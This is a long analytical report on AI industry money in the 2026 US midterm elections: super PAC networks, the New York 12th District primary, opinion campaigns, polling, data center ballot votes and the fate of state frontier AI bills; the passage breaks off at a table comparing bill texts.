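The first and larger AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed the network's donors in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

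Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs that buy the ads: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that tries to influence public opinion. The network says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, and it wants one national framework for AI. NOTUS describes that phrase as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

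The individual gifts and Perplexity's add up to $75.1 million, but many accounts of the network give $125 million. The complaint reaches the higher figure by adding $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. The two men together gave the same amount, so the complaint may have counted that money twice. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at more than $75 million in June. Leading the Future had already claimed $125 million in January, but NOTUS reported that this included affiliated nonprofits, and the super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million.

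The money Leading the Future had left at the end also suggests the lower figure of $75 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) repeats the $125 million figure but finds that the network had paid out only about $52 million shortly before the election. Subtracting that from $75 million leaves $23 million, and the network finished with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

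These sums are small for the people who gave them. As a share of the stake in OpenAI that Brockman described in court in 2026, the couple's gift is

$25 million ÷ $30 billion ≈ 0.08 percent.

For a household with $452,000, the average wealth of the bottom 90 percent of Americans, the same share is about $380. Brockman can't easily sell the stake, so the gift may have been a larger share of the couple's available cash than of their wealth. But people this wealthy could pay for several such networks with little change in how they live.

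### Public First and the condition on Anthropic's gift

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, supports three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The network wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. According to the Texas Tribune, it also wants legal protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that developers tell the authorities in advance what they are building.

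Both networks accept some safeguards, and their demands overlap on protecting children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and many news organizations reported that the money would pay for election ads. In April, Anthropic told Transformer that it had forbidden that use. The company gave another $20 million in July, and Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift can "be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government.

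The condition may have had a legal motive, since companies with federal contracts are barred from making political contributions. Anthropic disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with that ban. The condition also restricts less than it seems to. For example, Public First Action ran an ad that may count as public education, though it said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

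Money for education can also allow the nonprofit to spend more on elections. If it spends $40 million from Anthropic on education, it can, under the usual reading of the law, spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections.

The identities of those other donors are mostly secret. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By Koltai's figures, it had given its super PACs $24.3 million before the election. Carson says that employees of OpenAI, Google and X have donated to the group, but does not say how much.

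The super PACs' own donors are public. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. His donation was 0.006 percent of his estimated fortune in August 2026, equivalent to about $29 for the household with $452,000.

Leading the Future therefore fits Winters's definition of oligarchy more clearly, because nearly all its known money comes from four people, at least three of them extremely rich. Public First might fit it just as well, but outsiders can't tell without knowing who gave the $24.3 million. The network demands transparency from AI developers, so keeping most of its own donors secret is awkward. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors either.

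Some of the money that organizers announced never appeared in an election. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, said his group would spend $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that a search of federal and state records found no spending. In April, an officer of the group filed to dissolve it, then canceled the filing 11 minutes later.

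### Meta's committees in the states

Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. One supports candidates in California who favor light regulation, and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, opposes strict AI rules in other states, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Meta said it was prepared to put tens of millions of dollars into each, Future Caucus reported. A Republican strategist and a Democratic consulting firm run one of them. Meta and Google also fund a third committee for California's legislative races.

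A company that wants to prevent more state rules on frontier AI has good reason to care who sits in state legislatures, and state campaigns cost less than federal ones. Another Meta committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries, which would be a modest sum in a U.S. Senate race but is a large one for a state legislative seat. The spending may have had little to do with frontier models, because Texas was also about to debate rules for data centers, and Meta owns several there.

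Baker (2026) reports in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new group linked to the AI industry bought a burst of ads in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. The office is unusually important for AI because OpenAI, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a 35-year-old New York assemblyman who once worked for the software company Palantir. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Democrats win the district easily, so the primary would almost certainly decide who went to Congress.

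Leading the Future soon made Bores its main target. In an early ad, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First responded with ads supporting Bores. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who favors AI regulation, founded a separate super PAC that had spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores by the day before the vote.

Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he told the two companies from the stage on election night that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

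The published totals for the race differ by millions:

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Groups counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan Public, June 22 | No separate figure | No separate figure | Over $15 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, before the vote |
| Rogelberg, June 26 | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs |
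| Sledge, October 29 | No separate figure | No separate figure | $21.3 million | The two networks only |
| Stan, November 5 | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million | The two networks only |

The first total is low because it leaves out the last days of the campaign. The others include nearly the same amount for Leading the Future, so they differ almost entirely in what they include for Bores's supporters. Rogelberg's figure includes groups outside the Public First network, such as Larsen's, which probably explains much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. On any of these counts, the AI money for Bores was well over one and a half times the AI money against him.

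It is hard to credit Leading the Future with Bores's defeat, because Lasher was the favorite and Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, supported him with $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent on the race. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. Calvin thinks the backlash lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is on Bores's side of the issue, and $15 million in friendly advertising would raise most candidates' support even without a backlash.

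Leading the Future did not get a friendlier member of Congress, and it did not celebrate when Bores lost. Lasher put his name on the same bill as Bores, but the network did not target him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the message is aimed at people who lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. Cautious legislators might still learn from the race that they can safely vote for an AI bill but risk being targeted if they become well known for writing one.

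### What the ads left out

Bores's race was unusual because the ads mentioned AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in the midterms and found that the AI networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Think Big promoted a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both. Public First's committees also ran ads in Texas for a Republican and a Democrat that took opposite attitudes toward Trump.

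The networks had good reasons to avoid mentioning AI in their ads. In a March poll by NBC News, 57 percent of voters said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue, so an ad about crime or Trump was likely to sway more voters.

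This means voters couldn't judge a candidate by what the sponsor wanted. A victory won with such ads also doesn't show whether voters agree with the sponsor on AI. The candidates, however, know who paid for the ads. Such advertising resembles the "stealth politics" of billionaires, except that anyone who knows the name Leading the Future can easily look up the committee's main donors.

The producers of the ads are harder to identify. According to Campaign Legal Center's complaint, Think Big made 96.8 percent of its payments, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission made about 94 percent of its payments to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, listed Nevada mail centers as their addresses, and had no websites. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television ads, text messages, consulting and even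 banking fees.

Campaign Legal Center concludes that the two companies just pass money on to the real vendors, whom a super PAC must legally name. The pattern is suspicious, but a complaint contains only the accuser's side, and a super PAC may legally hire one contractor to manage everything. Payments through such companies had passed $30 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation.

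The alleged violation hides who received the money, though not who donated it. The missing information matters because super PACs must stay independent of the candidates they support, and a list of vendors can reveal that a super PAC and a candidate share consultants.

### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker. This fits with White's other totals of $250 million for crypto and AI together and about $170 million for crypto alone. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million from AI donors is much higher because it measures gifts to super PACs and dark money groups. Some of that money went to nonprofits, and some was still unspent after the election.

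Most of the spending came early. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42 percent of it on the fight over Bores. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. A network that wants friends in both parties also has a simpler reason to avoid close general elections: they decide which party controls Congress, so intervening can make enemies. Both parties spend so much on these races that another million dollars may change very little.

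Money probably matters more in a primary for an open seat, where voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his Texas primary, according to the Texas Tribune, and he won the nomination for a seat that a Republican was leaving. Two other Republicans it backed for open Texas seats had also won their nominations by March, but nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the ads.

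Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the total at $4.8 million, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) at $4.5 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, at just under $4.1 million. White's figure is the lowest even though it includes the primary runoff, so late filings may explain some of the difference.

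White also counted nine losses for the crypto and AI super PACs in the first 12 competitive races with a result, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto money in Ohio makes up most of the losing total. The AI groups' record looks different once crypto is removed:

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million or more for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
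| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); Larsen's group, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
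| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by tech workers, favors stronger regulation. White describes Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. The Republican lost seven of these eight races, regardless of which group had supported or opposed the candidate. Public First's victory in Colorado and Leading the Future's defeat in South Carolina may therefore reflect only a bad year for Republicans.

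The same problem affects Newsweek's finding that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. If most House Republicans have such records, most of the losers would too, even if no voter cared about AI. Local ballot measures on data centers are better evidence that voters cared, because they didn't involve candidates or parties. Voters rejected the data centers in 40 of 41 measures. But people can oppose a large building nearby without supporting safety rules for frontier models, and South Carolina was mostly about that kind of local opposition.

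OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was probably right about elections, but the strategy also depends on its effect on politicians who were never targeted.

### Whether the threat deters legislators

The win rates that committees like to cite are weak evidence of their power, because a committee can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

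Even an accurate win rate would not measure deterrence, which is the effect that matters. A legislator who is afraid of the ads doesn't file the bill, so no vote takes place and the committee has no reason to spend money in that legislator's district. A low win rate can't disprove deterrence, since some politicians may want to avoid an $8 million attack even if they expect to win anyway.

There are reasons to doubt that the threat is very strong. A legislator's risk of becoming the next target is roughly

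campaigns the fund can afford ÷ legislators who defy it.

With just over $20 million left, Leading the Future could pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. If four legislators lead the push for frontier rules, each has a 50 percent chance of becoming a target, compared with 2 percent if 100 do. The threat works best when only a few politicians care about an issue, as was true of frontier AI in 2025, and weakens as the issue becomes popular. Donors could easily refill the fund, as the Brockmans' gift shows.

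Public First tries to reduce the same fear by promising that no official who supports safeguards "will stand alone". The effect of that promise also depends on what politicians believe about the money. For two months, they could read the false claim that Anthropic was financing election ads. In Transformer's view, this gave some of them political cover to support stronger rules, but nobody has measured this effect.

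Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing legislators who plan to run for Congress, who have much to fear from a super PAC, with colleagues who are about to retire. If the threat works, the first group should have introduced fewer frontier AI bills after August 2025 relative to the second. Researchers could also compare successive drafts of a bill to see whether its sponsor removed provisions soon after a network threatened to get involved. An advocacy group could run an experiment like Kalla and Broockman's, in which it asks legislators to sponsor a bill after telling some of them, chosen at random, about the ads against Bores.

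So far the evidence is mostly expert opinion, and the experts disagree. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry", but did not name anyone who had given up a bill. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the networks mainly want to elect people who already agree with them. He adds that new members of Congress have little influence, which would make electing allies a slow way to change policy.

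Legislators who have spoken publicly don't sound intimidated, but they are a biased sample, because politicians who gave in to a threat would be unlikely to announce it. Bores said that the ads against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his campaign for the state senate, won, and promised to keep working on AI.

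Better evidence comes from Illinois, where nearly the whole legislature voted in the spring for a bill requiring outside audits of frontier developers (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future had existed for nine months by then and had begun attacking Bores. If fear of its money were widespread, at least a sizable minority should have voted no. But the vote came before Bores lost, so it can't show whether his defeat frightened anyone.

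The clearest reported case of fear in 2026 involved the White House rather than campaign money. Republicans in several states held back on AI bills because they were afraid of angering the White House, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). A bill in Utah died after the White House sent legislators a memo attacking it. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to complain about officials pressing their colleagues to abandon such bills. If Republicans introduced fewer AI bills in 2026, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop came from this pressure and how much from fear of the super PACs, because the president and Leading the Future wanted much the same thing.

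## Attempts to shape public opinion on AI

Campaign money can help choose who makes a decision, while opinion shaping can change what people want, or think is possible, before anyone runs for office or writes a bill. Winters considers opinion shaping the more powerful of the two, with the estate tax fight as an example.

The claim is hard to test because successful persuasion leaves little conflict to observe. If voters don't care about frontier rules, a legislator who ignores the subject is representing them, even if someone paid to make voters indifferent. Researchers can at least check whether opinion moved toward the funders' position after the spending began. They have to do this separately for voters, experts and officials because these groups get their information from different places.

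### Advertising to voters

Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, started in fall 2025 with a plan to spend at least $10 million on ads by spring. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), its main message was that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group's early spending included $500,000 to $600,000 on ads that asked people to help the American industry "beat China" by entering their contact details. The group then announced that it had 500,000 grassroots supporters, at a cost of about a dollar each. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First network, called the list "vaporware". The people on it are probably real, but filling in a web form is weak evidence of commitment. Some may also have misunderstood the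 cause, because the group said in one ad that "Congress must act now", while its template letter asked legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations.

Axios reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) that by August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was starting to promote data centers. In September and October, the group ordered at least $2.5 million of television ads in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas, according to Donnelly and Takver's *Pro-AI Data Center Group Spending At Least $2.54M on TV Ads* (2026). In one Ohio ad, it credited data centers with more than 95,000 jobs and promised that "politicians or special interests" wouldn't build the future, although its own backers are arguably special interests.

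The Ohio ads were a small test of what advertising can do. They cost about 30 cents per registered voter and, in total, 4 percent of the $64 million that the crypto industry spent on the state's 2026 Senate race.

The source of the $50 million is mostly undisclosed. Build American AI had received only $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, and the super PAC's later accounts make a $50 million transfer unlikely. Most of the money probably came directly from donors whom the nonprofit doesn't have to name.

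Supporters of regulation have similar sums available. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action total $40 million, all for purposes other than elections. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), the company said that the group opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Public First Action describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although Transformer pointed out that its only disclosed donor was a technology company worth $380 billion. The amount of the $40 million spent on advertising is not public, so the two campaigns' advertising can't be compared directly.

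Industry groups also run campaigns that aren't aimed at a particular bill. In *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*, the trade association TechNet describes its effort as educating the public about how AI improves lives.

Paid influencers are harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 people on X whom a marketing company called Urban Legend had probably paid to share AI-related articles. Most didn't disclose any payment. The articles often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and only three were cautious about AI. One post included an ad disclosure and mentioned Build American AI.

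Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a nonprofit that criticizes the industry, but its evidence is easy to check. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address that seems to serve only Urban Legend. This is good evidence that Urban Legend organized the posts, but weak evidence about who paid for them. The posts also differ from stealth politics, in which billionaires give money openly but hide their opinions, because here the opinions were public and the funding was hidden.

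### China and the "patchwork"

One argument against strict American rules is that they would slow American developers while Chinese developers catch up. This argument is strongest against rules that delay or forbid a model's release, and weak against disclosure rules, which cost very little compared with a large developer's revenue. China also regulates its developers. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment before many chatbots are released to the public, though mainly to control their political content.

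The argument that regulation would help China is older than frontier AI rules. Facebook gave $4 million in 2019 and 2020 to start the American Edge Project, which made that argument against regulating big technology companies. The argument could still be true, but the industry has used it against several very different laws. Some people who make it also want to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, which would help those companies much more than an American reporting requirement would.

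Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI but would not give up safety rules to develop it faster. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of respondents to the same survey would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred speed.

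Gallup's question didn't mention China, but one by the polling company Change Research did. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if this might mean losing the lead to China. A majority had made a similar choice in March 2025, so a year of warnings about China had not reversed that preference.

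The "patchwork" argument is that developers can't follow 50 different state laws. It has some merit because developers release a model to the whole country at once, so the strictest state can set the rule for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators. States could also define incidents differently or set conflicting reporting deadlines.

For frontier developers, though, the cost would be modest. If ten states passed safety laws with no overlap, and each cost a developer $50 million a year, the generous estimate used earlier for one law, the total would be $500 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The burden would be much heavier for small companies, but computing thresholds exempt most of them.

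The argument also supports a national law better than no law. In the spring of 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 52 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, so the industry's call for a national law is fairly popular. But Transformer found that Build American AI and its affiliates had never explained in any detail what their national standard would require, even though they had supported efforts to overturn state laws.

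### Paying for expertise

Technology companies fund many of the people who study them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that 58 percent of AI faculty at four leading universities had received financial support from large technology companies. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. Anthropic gives money to NPR, which disclosed this in its article on AI campaign spending.

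Funding can influence conclusions without anyone lying. A 2017 review by the medical research network Cochrane found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached conclusions favorable to the sponsor about a third more often than other studies did. No comparable figure exists for AI policy, which has no equivalent of a drug trial. The closest test is what happens when a funded expert criticizes the funder. In 2017 the think tank New America, which Google funded, dismissed the antitrust scholar Barry Lynn and his team after he praised a European fine against the company. New America denied that Google was involved and blamed Lynn's conduct toward colleagues.

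Experts sometimes publish bad news for their funders. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, published a survey titled *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

The largest donor on the side of regulation is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He provides most of the money for Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices through another organization. It had also given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

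This is one of the best-documented cases in which a billionaire may have influenced a frontier AI rule by funding experts, and the rule became stricter. Profit is an unlikely motive, because the foundation began funding work on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. RAND denied that donors determined its advice, and the White House might have chosen the same threshold without RAND. Any influence was short-lived, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

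Conservative institutions are building their own expertise on AI. The America First Policy Institute (2025) announced a three-year, $10 million AI program that it described as aligned with the Trump administration's work. An institute that close to a president may influence officials more than a university does, but it may mostly supply arguments for decisions they have already made.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

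In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure its business. It did so as part of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home in August, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California safety bill that legislators were still considering.

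Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics or coordinating with them. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, and Kwon said this raised reasonable questions. Encode denied receiving funding from Musk.

The explanation is plausible for questions about donors, but much less so for the request for messages about SB 53, because Musk's lawsuit wasn't about that bill. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

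A large company can easily afford such a demand, while a nonprofit with a few employees may have to spend much of its time and money on lawyers. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover his organization because of the subpoena. Neither he nor Calvin stopped criticizing OpenAI, and SB 53 became law that September. If the subpoenas silenced anyone, it was probably a smaller group that decided not to get involved, and such decisions rarely become public.

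### What Americans told pollsters

Polls find strong support for AI regulation regardless of who funds them. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is an advocacy group that wants more regulation, but Fox News, which has a conservative audience, also found that most voters consider the matter urgent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and the Pew Research Center, which have no stake in the outcome, report their own surveys in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) and *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

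| Survey | What people had to judge | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop fast |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
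| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring and summer 2026 | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% "too little" in spring, 68% in summer |
| Fox News, May 2026 | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

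Most of these questions are vague. Gallup asked about keeping rules without naming any, and a respondent could have been thinking of privacy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closer to actual frontier rules. It found that 89 percent supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Support would probably fall somewhat in a real campaign, because people readily agree to such proposals in a survey, where nobody argues the other side.

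*OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (Axios, 2026) reports that in Leading the Future's own poll, 52 percent of voters expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one. When Pew asked about AI's impact on society, 16 percent answered positive and 40 percent negative. The negative shares are close, but Pew also let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 44 percent did. About four in five of those people would have to choose "positive" in the absence of a middle option to bring Pew's result up to 52 percent. That share seems high, so other differences in wording or sampling probably matter too.

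Public opinion has moved against the industry. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, about the same as in 2023. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent. The ads may still have had an effect, since opinion could have worsened more without them. A good test would compare similar towns inside and outside the television markets where Build American AI advertised.

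### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40. According to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

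Ohio had 21 of the measures, and Build American AI's ads there had just finished. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centers. Several of the bans won more than 70 percent of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it.

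These places aren't typical, because people put a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong. But national polling also shows opposition. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans were opposed too.

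It is less clear how much the issue influenced votes for candidates. In the NBC poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said in the webinar Mills covered that AI ranked last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1 percent. Both numbers can be right if NBC let people call several issues major while Buchanan's firm looked for the most important one.

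People can oppose data centers without supporting frontier rules. Neighbors worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land, which a model's safety plan doesn't address. A local ban doesn't make a model safer, since the developer can train the same model in another state. Someone could reasonably want both a data center, for its tax revenue, and strict testing of the models inside it, or oppose both.

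The two opinions have also moved separately. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to a local data center rose from 49 to 61 percent in the Annenberg surveys, while the share wanting more regulation hardly changed. If both came from the same fear of AI, they should have risen together. They are still somewhat related, since ITIF found that most Americans support building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but fewer do when the purpose is to train AI models.

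The votes may nevertheless cost developers more than a safety law would. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity. If oligarchs could get their way on anything that threatened their wealth, they should have been able to prevent this.

### Whether officials were easier to persuade

Many federal officials agree with the industry. Swartz writes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, have argued that regulation could cause America to lose its lead. But Build American AI's ads can't have persuaded the administration to take this position, because Trump revoked Biden's order nine months before the group existed.

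Personal access is a better explanation than advertising. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, and Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence. Trump may also have chosen such advisers because he already wanted less regulation. The administration itself now tries to persuade the public. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that it portrays effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, as the enemy.

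Lobby groups can also influence what officials believe voters want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they often misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. Build American AI's list of supporters could also mislead officials, by making a sign-up obtained with a dollar of advertising look like a concerned constituent, but no one has measured whether it has.

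Some officials became less supportive of the industry where voters were angry. In August, Build American AI praised Texas governor Greg Abbott's approach to data centers as a model for other states. In September, Abbott told regulators to stop issuing permits for data centers, and in November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more skeptical before the election and won.

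The AI industry has so far failed to persuade voters, and there is little evidence that its paid campaigns converted officials who didn't already agree. Officials can still disregard the polls on frontier rules, because few people choose a candidate based on safety plans or incident reports. The industry benefits from that lack of attention, but its own spending may be drawing attention to the issue. Axios reported after the June primaries that the money had made AI a more visible issue.

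## What happened to California's and New York's frontier AI bills

Legislators in California and New York passed bills that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but the laws their governors eventually signed mostly require disclosure. Comparing the drafts shows when each strict provision was removed and often who had objected to it.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it.

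### Tracing a change to its cause

Process tracing is a way to explain a single event by asking what evidence each possible cause would have left, then looking for it. An inference is strong if the evidence would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

| Possible cause of a change | Evidence it should leave |
| --- | --- |
| Company money | A company asks for the change through lobbyists or donors, the text changes soon afterward in the way it asked, and poorer groups with similar arguments get nowhere |
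| Academics' objections | The change follows their advice even where companies gain nothing |
| Start-ups' fears | New exemptions help small developers more than large ones |
| Cost to the state | A budget committee removes new offices and programs |
| The governor's own politics | The change comes from the governor's office and fits other things the governor wants |

Company money is hard to separate from company expertise, which Winters doesn't count as oligarchic power.

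### The texts compared

The table is based on the official California texts and, for New York, on the legislature's bill and law firms' summaries of the final act. All the thresholds are measured in training operations.

| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | SB 53, as signed | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
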